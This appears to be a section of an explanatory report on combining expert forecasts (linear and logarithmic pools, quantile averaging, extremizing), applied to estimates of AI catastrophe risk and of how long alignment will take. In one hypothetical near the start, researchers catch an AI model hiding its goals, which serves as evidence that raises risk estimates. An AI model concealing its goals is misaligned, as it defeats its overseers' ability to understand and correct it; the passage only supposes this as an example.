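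In a linear pool, an event's pooled probability depends only on the probabilities the experts gave it. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, note that geometric pooling lacks this property. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, cite a proof that with three or more outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that has this property and always agrees with unanimous experts.

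Anyone who pools logarithmically therefore has to fix the list of outcomes beforehand. Otherwise an organiser could lower the pooled risk by asking about more kinds of catastrophe.

### Evidence before or after pooling

The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than the linear pool. In the earlier example, researchers catch a model hiding its goals and everyone's odds triple, so the skeptic goes from 0.12% to 0.36% and the concerned expert from 20% to 42.9%.

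The group can pool these new estimates, or it can take the old pooled estimate and triple its odds.

| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 21.6% | 25.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.94% | 4.94% |

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the evidence arrives before or after pooling. Shared evidence adds the same amount, ln 3, to everyone's log odds, so it also adds ln 3 to their weighted average when the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, since the group behaves like a single person who follows Bayes' rule. It prevents a kind of manipulation that the linear pool allows, in which someone who wants a lower figure arranges for the group to hear the evidence before its members' estimates are pooled.

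A good defence of the linear pool is that the discrepancy in the table comes from keeping the weights fixed when the evidence favours one expert over the other. The finding should also change how much we trust each expert. If the finding is three times as likely when the answer is yes, the concerned expert gave it about 1.4 times the probability that the skeptic did. Bayes' rule then raises the concerned expert's weight from 50% to 58%, and the linear pool of the updated estimates becomes 25.1%, the same as pooling first and then updating.

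External Bayesianity also requires everyone to agree on the strength of the evidence, and the camps usually don't. Without that agreement, they have no shared update to apply to the pool.

### What a zero does

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities, so a single estimate of zero can make the result zero. If 21 people put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and one puts it at 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0%, while the linear pool is 28.6%. If another person says 100%, the products for catastrophe and for no catastrophe are both zero, and the logarithmic pool is undefined.

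Many writers regard this veto as a serious defect, but Baccelli and Stewart argue that it can be an advantage. Suppose, for example, that two people know a die is fair. One learns that the roll was even and assigns probability 1/3 to each of 2, 4 and 6. The other learns that it was above 3 and assigns probability 1/3 to each of 4, 5 and 6. Someone who knew both facts would conclude that the roll was 4 or 6, with equal probability.

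The logarithmic pool gives exactly this answer, because it assigns zero probability to any outcome that either person knows to be false. The linear pool assigns a probability of one sixth each to 2 and 5, although one person knows that the roll was not 2 and the other knows that it was not 5.

Baccelli and Stewart prove a general version for experts who start from the same prior (their probabilities before seeing evidence) and learn only true facts. Under some further conditions about what the experts' reports reveal, geometric pooling gives the belief of an ideal observer who has learned everything the experts know. Linear pooling does this only in trivial cases.

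Baccelli and Stewart call the shared prior restrictive, and it doesn't fit the dispute over AI. Nobody has learned a fact that rules out catastrophe the way learning that a die roll was even rules out a 5. The two sides also seem to have started from different assumptions. Baccelli and Stewart quote the economist Robert Aumann's view that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are implicitly exchanging information, but not when their priors differ.

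### A scoring rule for each pool

The two pools also correspond to the two scoring rules introduced earlier. Suppose someone has to make a forecast on a subject they know nothing about, and two equally trusted experts say 10% and 50%. They could toss a coin to decide which expert to copy. If the event happens, the copied forecast has an average Brier score of (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. If it doesn't, the average is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13.

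The linear pool of 30% beats copying in both cases. So does the logarithmic pool of 25% when the log score is used:

| Rule and strategy | Score if yes | Score if no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier, copy an expert at random | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier, linear pool (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Log, copy an expert at random | −1.50 | −0.40 |
| Log, logarithmic pool (25%) | −1.39 | −0.29 |

Compared with copying an expert at random, the linear pool improves the Brier score by 0.04 and the logarithmic pool improves the log score by 0.11, whether or not the event happens. No other forecast can guarantee as large an improvement in the same score, because raising the forecast would worsen the score if the event doesn't happen, and lowering it would worsen the score if it does. For example, the logarithmic pool's forecast of 25% has a Brier score of 0.56 if the event happens, which is worse than copying an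 expert at random.

Neyman and Roughgarden prove this for a large family of scoring rules, each with its own matching pool. They also describe a business in which a client pays a forecaster according to some scoring rule, and the forecaster hires experts and pays each of them by the same rule, in proportion to their weight. The matching pool gives the forecaster the largest guaranteed profit, and that profit is the same whatever the outcome.

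They interpret the choice of scoring rule as a judgment about how different two probabilities are, because the log score differs greatly between very small probabilities and the Brier score hardly differs. Someone who thinks a 0.1% risk of extinction and a one-in-a-billion risk are both effectively zero therefore has a reason to use the linear pool, while someone who thinks the difference is important has a reason to use the logarithmic pool.

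But the theorem only compares each pool with copying an expert at random. Both pools pass that test when the experts' estimates are 0.12% and 20%, so the theorem doesn't show whether the linear pool's 10.06% or the logarithmic pool's 1.70% is closer to the truth.

### The argument over which pool to use

Averaging log odds is a popular default among forecasters. Besides external Bayesianity, its supporters point out that the mean of the probabilities barely changes when an extreme forecast becomes more extreme. If the skeptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would have fallen from 10.06% to 10.00%, and the logarithmic pool from 1.70% to 0.17%. Skeptics with good grounds for the lower number would have strong evidence, and averaging probabilities discards nearly all of it.

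The clearest objection in the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* is that averaging log odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds for each outcome separately gives about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Pooling the three outcomes jointly and rescaling gives a third each, but then the pooled probability of A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C.

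The post also says the linear pool is exactly right when one expert has used all the available information well, the others have nothing to add, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the same rule from the laws of probability. When exactly one of several alternatives applies, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities under each, weighted by how likely each alternative is. If either the concerned group's view or the skeptics' view is the sound one, with an even chance of each, the overall probability is 10.06%.

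Extreme probabilities don't necessarily come from strong evidence. The post imagines two experts predicting the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's estimate for that sequence is what anyone would say about a fair coin, while the second expert is claiming to know something remarkable. A skeptic's estimate of one in a million could similarly come from careful study or be a default for events that have never happened.

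Averaging log odds is sometimes correct, although the post claims it never is. The die is one counterexample, provided the experts report on all six faces. Tammet and colleagues give another, in which two experts start from an even chance and have independent evidence, but each overstates their log odds by a factor of two. Independent evidence adds up in log odds, so the right method is to halve each expert's reported log odds and add the results, which is the same as averaging the reports.

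A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a different case, in which all the experts follow the same stream of news but each stops at a random moment. Those who stop later know more, and their forecasts tend to be more extreme. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. The post's author agreed that the reasons were compelling.

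Another commenter offered a lottery as a counterexample to averaging probabilities. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million, which is much more sensible.

In a reply, the numbers are the same but the question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate one in 100 million based on the length of the sequence. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and estimates one in ten. Here the mean is too low and the logarithmic pool is far too low. No formula that uses only the ten estimates can be right in both cases.

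Sometimes neither pool can give the right answer. In the post's example, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against, so the combined evidence is 9 to 1 against and the probability should be 10%. If they had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Both pools return 25% in either case, because they never go outside the range of the experts' estimates. Extremizing is an attempt to correct for this.

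For the 22 forecasts, the choice between the two pools depends mainly on whether the forecasters with the lowest numbers know something the others don't, and their comments give no sign that they do. The two who gave one in a million had trouble with a typo and with the number of zeros, and removing them more than doubles the logarithmic pool. That makes the figure of 1.19% hard to defend, even for someone who generally prefers averaging log odds. The trimmed version, at 2.1%, is easier to defend. The mean of 11.9% instead assumes that each of the 22 is equally likely to have the right view. This seems closer to the actual dispute, since the forecasters appear to differ more in their overall views of AI than in which pieces of evidence they hold. But under this assumption, the weight each view receives depends on whom the organisers invited.

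### Tests on real forecasts

Averaging log odds has a good record on ordinary questions. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling methods using about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. Averaging log odds beat both the mean and the median, and extremized versions did even better.

Averaging log odds also did best in a comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. With equal weights, it had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved all three scores by more than these small differences, to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122.

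Part of the advantage may come from correcting for underconfidence rather than from log odds as such. Forecasters on Metaculus were underconfident for years, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%, and the average of log odds usually lies further from 50% than the mean does. The concerned group and the skeptics may not be underconfident.

Results from language models are more mixed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined repeated forecasts by one system, and averaging log odds did not consistently beat the mean. It did help when a run failed, because the system then recorded 50%, which has log odds of zero. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the mean drops by nine percentage points, but the average of log odds drops by only about four. Compared with the mean, the logarithmic pool is therefore distorted less by a careless 50% but more by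 a careless estimate of one in a billion.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used past results to set the weights. They tested 70 language-model forecasters in 16 groups, each with over 1,000 shared questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models, combined in a linear pool with learned weights, matched or beat the strongest model. This is good evidence for pooling, and for the linear pool when there are enough past results to set its weights, but no comparable set of resolved questions exists for existential catastrophe.

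None of these tests was about a gap like the one between 0.12% and 20%. The Metaculus calculation used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, and nine of the eleven skeptics' forecasts were at or below 1%. In an older experiment by Seaver (1978), 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the two pools did about equally well. But the individual forecasts ran from 5% to 95%, where the pools give similar answers. The usual scoring methods can also hide a difference at the low end. Tammet and colleagues point out that different pools often lead to the same yes-or-no call at a 50% threshold. Both 10.06% and 1.70% count as "no". Even the Brier score would barely separate them, because if the true chance were 1.70%, forecasting 10.06% every time would worsen the average score by only 0.007.

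A more useful test would collect events to which one group of informed people gave a probability of about 0.1% and another gave about 20%, and count how many happened. Out of a hundred such events, about ten should happen if the linear pool is right, and about two if the logarithmic pool is right. As the lottery and the virus show, the events would also have to resemble the AI dispute in ways other than the probabilities people gave.

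## Pooling estimates of how many years alignment will take

An estimate of how long alignment will take assigns some probability to every possible number of years, so pooling two camps' estimates means combining two probability curves. Some methods keep both camps' answers in the combined curve, while others produce an answer that neither camp believes.

### Three ways to combine two curves

The two camps in this example and their numbers are invented. The optimists' median is 2 years and the pessimists' is 40. Both camps' estimates are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve, and both have a log standard deviation of 0.5. The optimists are therefore 90% sure that the work will take between 0.9 and 4.6 years, and the pessimists are 90% sure of between 18 and 91 years.

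The linear pool averages the heights of the two curves at each number of years *t*:

f(t) = ½ f_opt(t) + ½ f_pess(t)

The logarithmic pool multiplies the heights, takes the square root and rescales by a constant *c* so that the total is 1:

f(t) = c √[f_opt(t) × f_pess(t)]

The third method averages years instead of probabilities. A camp's 10% quantile is the number of years within which it gives alignment a 10% chance of being solved. Quantile averaging takes the average of the two camps' 10% quantiles, then of their 20% quantiles, and so on for every probability *u*:

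q(u) = ½ q_opt(u) + ½ q_pess(u)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, explains the difference with a graph of cumulative probability. The linear pool averages the experts' curves vertically, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally. Quantile averaging is also called Vincentization, after a 1912 work by Vincent.

In the example, the logarithmic pool is another lognormal with the same log standard deviation and a median of 8.9 years. On the scale x = ln t, each camp's curve is proportional to exp[−(x − m)²/2σ²], where m is the logarithm of its median and σ is 0.5. Multiplying the curves and taking the square root averages the two exponents. The average of (x − ln 2)² and (x − ln 40)² is (x − ln 8.9)² plus a constant, which rescaling removes.

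Averaging quantiles on the log scale gives the same curve. At probability u, the optimists' log quantile is ln 2 + 0.5z and the pessimists' is ln 40 + 0.5z, where z is the standard normal quantile at u. Their average is ln 8.9 + 0.5z, which describes a lognormal with a median of 8.9 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool, or quantiles averaged on the log scale | Quantiles averaged in years |
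| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 8.9 years | 8.9 years | 21 years |
| Middle 90% | 1.1 to 76 years | 3.9 to 20 years | 9.2 to 48 years |
| Chance of 5 to 16 years | 3.3% | 75.5% | 29% |
| Solved within 5 years | 48% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Solved within 10 years | 50% | 59% | 7% |
| Solved within 20 years | 54% | 95% | 46% |

The linear pool has two peaks with little probability between them. It puts 3.3% on the range from 5 to 16 years because each camp puts 3.3% there. The logarithmic pool has a single peak and puts about three quarters of its probability in that range, where neither camp expects the answer.

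The linear and logarithmic pools both have a median of 8.9 years, so publishing only the median would hide the difference between them. The linear pool gives a much higher probability that alignment will be ready if dangerous AI arrives in 5 years, while the logarithmic pool does if it arrives in 20.

Averaging the quantiles in years gives a median of 21, halfway between 2 and 40. Quantile averaging gives a different result if time is measured in log years, while the linear and logarithmic pools don't change. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, which presents a forecasting group's estimates, defends the log scale by arguing that a forecaster is about as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low. That seems right for research projects, since a guess about a 2-year job can be 20 years too high but not 20 years too low.

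The logarithmic pool matches quantile averaging on the log scale only because the two camps are equally confident. If the optimists' log standard deviation were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the averaged quantiles would still have a median of 8.9 years, but the logarithmic pool's median would drop to 3.6. The logarithmic pool moves towards whichever camp has the narrower distribution, so a camp can gain influence by overstating its confidence.

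### What a peak in the middle assumes

The linear pool assumes that one of the two camps is right, with an even chance of each, while the logarithmic pool favors years that neither camp rules out. The pessimists' curve is practically zero at 2 years and the optimists' is practically zero at 40, so the logarithmic pool puts most of its weight on the years in between, where both curves are also low. Before rescaling, the combined curve adds up to only 1.1%, so it has to be multiplied by 89 to reach 100%. A factor that large means the camps' forecasts barely overlap.

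Quantile averaging produces a compromise between the experts' distributions. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) defines this compromise as the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the experts' distributions, where distance depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. This is a reasonable property for a summary, but whether the result is a good forecast depends on why the experts disagree.

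*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge et al., 2023) compares averaging quantiles with the linear pool for epidemic forecasting, where officials often have to combine models before they can test them against outcomes. Averaging quantiles assumes that each forecast is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, so high and low errors should cancel, and the gap between forecasts is noise, like the gap between two readings of a thermometer. The linear pool assumes that each forecast describes a possible future and that the gap between them is real uncertainty.

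A formula that Howerton and colleagues give shows how much depends on this:

variance of the linear pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

On the log scale, the variance within each hypothetical camp averages 0.25, and the variance of the camps' means is 2.24. Disagreement between the camps therefore accounts for about 90% of the linear pool's variance. Quantile averaging on the log scale removes the variance between camps and keeps the 0.25 within them.

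The pooled distribution should peak between the two camps' estimates if both are noisy estimates of the same quantity. For example, everyone might agree on which research problems remain, and each camp might estimate the total by counting tasks and guessing how long each will take. If one camp guesses low and the other high, 9 years is more plausible than either 2 or 40. Nine years would also be plausible if the camps had opposite biases of similar size, perhaps because optimists forget delays and pessimists underrate help from AI research assistants.

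A pooled distribution that peaks between two camps' estimates is wrong if one camp's account is mistaken. Suppose the optimists think present training methods will carry over to superhuman systems and need only a couple of years of refinement. The pessimists think those methods will fail and that the field must develop a new theory, which takes decades. An average of nine years is too long if the methods carry over and too short if they fail. It would fit a world in which the methods partly fail, but neither camp has given any reason to expect that.

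The camps' stated confidence also counts against the noise explanation. If both were estimating the same thing with independent errors as small as they claim, their medians would be at least as far apart as 2 and 40 years only about once in 44,000 tries. Noise could still be the cause, but then both camps have greatly underestimated their errors, and a pooled curve as narrow as theirs would be much too narrow.

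Howerton and colleagues tested the two assumptions in a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people. Four models assumed different rates of spread. In one version, two of them also assumed that immunity wears off, and the other two assumed that it lasts. Waning immunity allows later waves, so this difference greatly affects the total number of cases in a year. The linear pool had peaks at 500–1,000 and 1,500–2,000 cases. Averaging quantiles moved the upper peak to 1,000–1,500, between the two outcomes the models predicted. Across ten possible truths, with 1,000 simulated outcomes for each, the linear pool scored better than quantile averaging 84% of the time.

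Waning immunity hardly affected the height of the epidemic's worst week, because the first wave was the largest. The models' predictions of that height therefore differed mainly because of their different speeds of spread. When the true speed was the average of the models' speeds, quantile averaging scored better for 71% of the outcomes.

The dispute over alignment looks more like the disagreement about immunity. The camps differ over whether good behaviour in today's models is strong evidence of how superhuman ones will behave, which is closer to a yes-or-no question than to a measurement. So the linear pool is the better default across camps. Within a camp, noise is a more plausible explanation for the differences. Three optimists with medians of 1, 2 and 4 years may well agree on what the work involves and differ only in their guesses about how long each step takes. Howerton and colleagues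 note that forecasts can fall into groups with similar assumptions, which may call for one method within each group and another across them. Here that would mean averaging the optimists' quantiles on the log scale, which gives a median of 2 years, doing the same for the pessimists, and combining the two results with a linear pool.

The linear pool can also mislead, because the low probability it gives to durations between the camps' estimates is only as reliable as the list of camps. The simulation always drew the truth from the range the models covered, and no one can guarantee the same for alignment. If a third account centred on 8.9 years, with the same log standard deviation of 0.5, deserved a weight of 20%, the chance that alignment takes 5 to 16 years would rise from 3% to 18%.

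### Tests of probability averaging against quantile averaging

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed mathematically that the two averages always have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. (In the invented example, this holds when quantiles are averaged in years, and both means are 23.8 years.) They also found that quantile averaging did better than the linear pool on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident. *Forecast combinations* cites Busetti (2017), who found that quantile averaging did better than the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases.

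Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His main mathematical point is that the width of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the invented pessimists moved from 40 years to 400, averaging on the log scale would raise the pooled median from 8.9 years to 28, but 90% of the pooled probability would still lie within a factor of 2.3 of the median.

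Cooke then tested the quantile average and the equally weighted linear pool on 49 expert panels run since 2006. In these panels, 530 experts had given medians and 90% intervals for 580 questions from their own fields with known answers. The test was whether the true values fell in each part of a pooled forecast about as often as they should. The quantile average failed this test at the 5% level in 28 panels, and the linear pool failed in 2. In 15 panels, the quantile average failed even at the 0.1% level.

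The quantile average was about twice as informative as the linear pool, on a measure that rewards narrow forecasts, but much of that precision was unjustified. Its central estimate, the average of the experts' medians, was also less accurate. The geometric mean of its errors was 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the linear pool.

The economists probably disagreed for different reasons than the experts on Cooke's panels did. Professional forecasters of growth and inflation look at much the same statistics, so their differences may be mostly noise. Cooke's panels covered subjects from ice sheets to political violence, and he shows two in which some experts' 90% intervals didn't overlap. The quantile average passed the test easily on one of these panels and failed about as badly as any method could on the other. The result depended on where the true values lay relative to the experts'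 answers, which nobody could have known beforehand. The alignment camps resemble these panels more than the economists, which is a further reason to distrust a narrow peak at nine years.

Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. In his example, experts have estimated how widely a pollutant spreads 10 km and 20 km downwind, and someone needs a figure for 15 km. A linear pool of the two could be wider than the estimate for 20 km, which would make no sense. Alignment has similar cases, where averaging that would misrepresent two camps can describe one person's view quite well. If a researcher expects 2 years of work to align a system as good as human researchers and 40 years to align a superintelligence, then about 9 years is a sensible first guess for a system in between.

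*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the choice between vertical and horizontal averaging as an empirical question for each application, and proposes a compromise that averages the cumulative curves at an angle between the two. A forecaster could use past outcomes to find the best angle, but there are none for alignment.

### When some of the probability is on "never"

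A lognormal curve assumes that alignment will eventually be solved, but many pessimists don't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the optimists give a 1% chance that nobody ever solves it and the pessimists give 40%. Suppose also that each camp expects the same dates as before if alignment is solved.

| Method | Pooled chance of "never" |
| --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 20.5% |
| Logarithmic pool of "never" and the dates together | 88% |
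| Logarithmic pool of "never" as a separate yes-or-no question | 7.6% |
| Quantile averaging | 40% |

The linear pool's 20.5% is halfway between 1% and 40%. The logarithmic pool's 88% is bizarre, because it is more than twice what even the pessimists believe. It results from treating "never" as one more outcome in the pool. For "never", the square root of 0.01 × 0.40 is 6.3%. The same calculation gives only 0.9% for all the dates together, and rescaling the two figures to a total of 100% gives "never" 88%. The camps disagree about "never" by a factor of forty, but multiplying their probabilities lowers the total for the dates even more, because each camp practically rules out the dates the other considers likely, and both consider the dates in between unlikely.

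Quantile averaging has to treat "never" as an infinite number of years. The pessimists' quantiles are infinite for every probability above 60%, and averaging any number with infinity gives infinity. The pooled chance of "never" therefore equals the most pessimistic expert's, however small that expert's weight. If one expert in a hundred thinks "never" is 60% likely, the pool has no median year. The comment on the Samotsvety estimates left the "N/A" entries out of the fit. If those entries mean "not by any date I'd name", leaving them out makes the pooled date too early.

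The cleanest approach is to ask for the probability that alignment is never solved, and then for dates assuming it is solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) takes a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year, assuming that happens. The median expert gave 80%, and the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. Because the dates are conditional, someone with exactly these median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50% = 40%, and would reach an even chance only some years later. Readers can easily miss this and take 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

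Splitting the question can also cause an error in the linear pool. Because the optimists think a solution is nearly certain, they contribute more of the pooled probability that alignment is solved. They should therefore get 62% of the weight on the dates once "never" is set aside. Keeping the weights equal would lower the chance of a solution within ten years from 50% to 40%. The simplest way to avoid this error is to average the camps' overall probabilities of success by each date. The resulting curve levels off at 79.5%, leaving a 20.5% chance of "never".

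### How AI forecasters have pooled dates

The best-known AI surveys and forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive, but the same pooling rules apply to estimates of when alignment will be solved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In October 2023, 1,714 researchers answered this question, each giving three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three pairs and then averaged the cumulative curves. The resulting linear pool reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

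Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so this method can't represent a chance that alignment is never solved. If a researcher gave only a 30% chance of success within fifty years, the fitted curve would put the other 70% on later dates.

The form of the question affected the pooled estimate as much as most pooling choices do. Half the respondents named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The pooled 50% date was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

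The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a much simpler rule, which is to take the median of the forecasters' medians. Its forecasters' median for when AI will be better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The rule can include answers of "never" by counting them as later than any date. But when forecasters fall into two camps, the median depends heavily on who took part, as it did for the 22 risk forecasts. With equal numbers of the invented optimists and pessimists, the median is 21 years. Adding one optimist changes it to 2 years, and adding one pessimist instead changes it to 40.

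Atkinson, updating a review of AI timelines by the research organisation Epoch, fitted gamma curves as Grace and colleagues did but averaged the log odds of the cumulative probabilities for each year. This gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, which Atkinson found "pretty similar" to the figures from the original method. For the invented camps, averaging log odds would put 96% on 5 to 16 years, an even taller middle peak than the logarithmic pool's. By year 5 the optimists are 97% sure that alignment is solved and the pessimists put the chance at about one in 63,000, so the pooled figure is 2%. By year 16 the optimists put the chance that it is still unsolved at about one in 63,000 and the pessimists put the chance that it is solved at 3%, so the pooled figure is 98%.

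## Extremizing a pooled forecast

Both pools stay within the range of the experts' estimates, even when the combined evidence justifies a forecast outside it. Extremizing can correct for this by moving the pooled forecast further from a chosen starting point than the experts' average is. The size of the adjustment should depend largely on information overlap, the share of their evidence that the experts have in common. The starting point also affects the direction of the adjustment, and forecasters often use 50% without defending it.

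### Why an average can be too timid

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates the problem with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. Two experts forecasting tomorrow's toss both start at 1/2. Each then sees the coin land heads once and moves to 2/3.

If both experts watched the same toss, together they know no more than either one alone, and the right pooled forecast is 2/3. If they watched different tosses, they have seen two heads between them, and the right forecast is 3/4. The experts report the same numbers in both cases, so an organiser who sees only the forecasts can't tell which answer is correct.

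Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a variant with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two experts estimate the probability that it has two heads. An expert who sees one toss land heads says 2/3, and an expert who sees tails says 0. If the experts watch different tosses, averaging their probabilities gives these results:

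| Tosses | How often this happens | Average forecast | Correct forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two heads | 62.5% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

Each expert is perfectly calibrated. When one says 2/3, the coin has two heads two thirds of the time. Their average stays too close to the 50% they started from, so it isn't calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that whenever calibrated forecasters disagree, any weighted average of their probabilities is too close to the overall frequency of the event.

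A sensible forecaster stays fairly close to their initial estimate to allow for evidence they haven't seen. A group of forecasters has collectively seen more of the evidence than any one member, so its forecast needs less of this caution, but averaging the members' forecasts keeps all of it.

### The formula

The simplest way to extremize is to raise the pooled odds to a power *a*. In log odds, this means multiplying by *a*:

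L' = aL

If *a* is 1, the forecast doesn't change. Values above 1 move it away from 50%, and values between 0 and 1 move it towards 50%, which is called anti-extremizing.

For the coin from the basket, two experts at 2/3 have pooled odds of 2:1. Setting *a* to 2 gives 4:1, or 80%, which is correct if they saw different tosses. For Neyman's coin, the odds need a smaller correction, from 2:1 to 3:1, so *a* is about 1.58. The first head already suggests that the coin favours heads, so a second head is less surprising and therefore weaker evidence.

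An even chance has log odds of zero, so multiplying L by *a* treats 50% as the starting point. For any other starting point, with log odds L₀, the formula is

L' = L₀ + a(L − L₀)

The term L − L₀ is how far the evidence has moved the experts on average. If they all started at L₀ and their evidence is independent given the outcome, the group should add their updates instead of averaging them. With equal weights, that means setting *a* to the number of experts. If they all have the same evidence, *a* should be 1.

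### The starting point decides the direction

The logarithmic pool of the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is 1.70%. Extremizing moves this figure further from the starting point. It lowers the figure if the starting point is 50%, because 1.70% then looks like strong evidence against catastrophe, but raises it if the starting point is 1%, because 1.70% then looks like weak evidence for catastrophe. The table uses *a* = 1.5 throughout.

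| Starting point | Logarithmic pool of 1.70% becomes | Linear pool of 10.06% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.23% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.68% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 0.98% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 27.1% |
| 0.1% | 6.7% | 54.2% |

The starting point alone changes the logarithmic pool's result about thirtyfold, from 0.23% to 6.7%. In the last row, the extremized linear pool gives 54%, far above even the concerned group's 20%. Extremizing is meant to allow results outside the range of the experts' estimates, but a result this high would need very good evidence for both the starting point and the value of *a*.

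The same thing happens with estimates of alignment difficulty. Logarithmic pooling of the three hypothetical researchers' estimates gives a 35% chance that alignment fails. Extremizing with *a* = 1.5 lowers this to 28% if the starting point is 50% and raises it to 54% if the starting point is 10%.

This gives each side an odd incentive once the forecasts are in. A lower starting point produces a higher extremized result, so a concerned expert who wants to raise the pooled figure has reason to argue that the risk looked tiny before anyone had evidence, while a skeptic has reason to argue that it looked large.

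### How overlap sets the amount

Satopää and colleagues model the evidence about a yes-or-no question as a pool of tiny particles, some for and some against. The event happens if the particles in favour outweigh those against. Each forecaster sees the total of only some of the particles and gives the correct probability given that total. In the simplest version, every forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool, and any two of them share a proportion λ of their evidence.

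The model measures forecasts in probit scores, which behave much like log odds. The probit score of a probability is the point on the standard normal curve with that much of the area to its left, so 50% has a score of 0 and 70% has a score of 0.52. For N forecasters, the best pooled forecast that the individual forecasts allow is their average probit score multiplied by

α = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N/[1 + (N − 1)λ]

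One can think of γ as the number of independent forecasters the group is worth. It equals 1 if they all have the same evidence, and N if none of their evidence overlaps. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence and both say 70%:

| Overlap | Multiply the probit score by | Pooled forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 70% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 71% |
| 50% | 1.44 | 77% |
| 0% | 2.65 | 92% |

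With an overlap of 90%, extremizing hardly matters.

"Information" here means only the evidence a forecaster actually uses. Two alignment researchers who read the same paper can therefore have different information if they rely on different parts of it.

The ideal forecast is the one that someone with all of the forecasters' information would make. Satopää and colleagues prove that if the forecasters differ in how much they know, the ideal forecast is more extreme than their average over half the time. The proof assumes that the forecasters are calibrated and share a starting point of 50%. Even then, the right multiplier can take any value, including one below 1.

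Satopää and colleagues estimate how much the forecasters' information overlaps from the forecasts alone, without any past results. Forecasts far from 50% suggest well-informed forecasters, and forecasts close to one another suggest high overlap. They tried this on forecasts of 123 world events by 44 superforecasters, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by April 2013. The average event had 24 forecasts, and 23 of the events happened. The model had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for averaging log odds and 0.132 for averaging probabilities. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and they present it only as a demonstration.

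The method could go badly wrong on AI risk. It would treat a skeptic's estimate of one in a million as a sign that the skeptic knows a great deal, but the number may just reflect those skeptics' trouble judging how many zeros a tiny probability should have. It would also treat the gap between the camps as a sign that they have different evidence, when the gap may just reflect their different starting assumptions.

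### Fitting the amount to past questions

Satopää and a different group of colleagues also fitted *a* when they compared pooling methods on geopolitical questions. The value with the best Brier score was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. Neyman reports that *a* = 2 did well on these data. The range is very wide for a small probability. Extremizing away from 50% with values in this range would turn the pooled 1.70% into anything from 0.9% to about one in 8 million.

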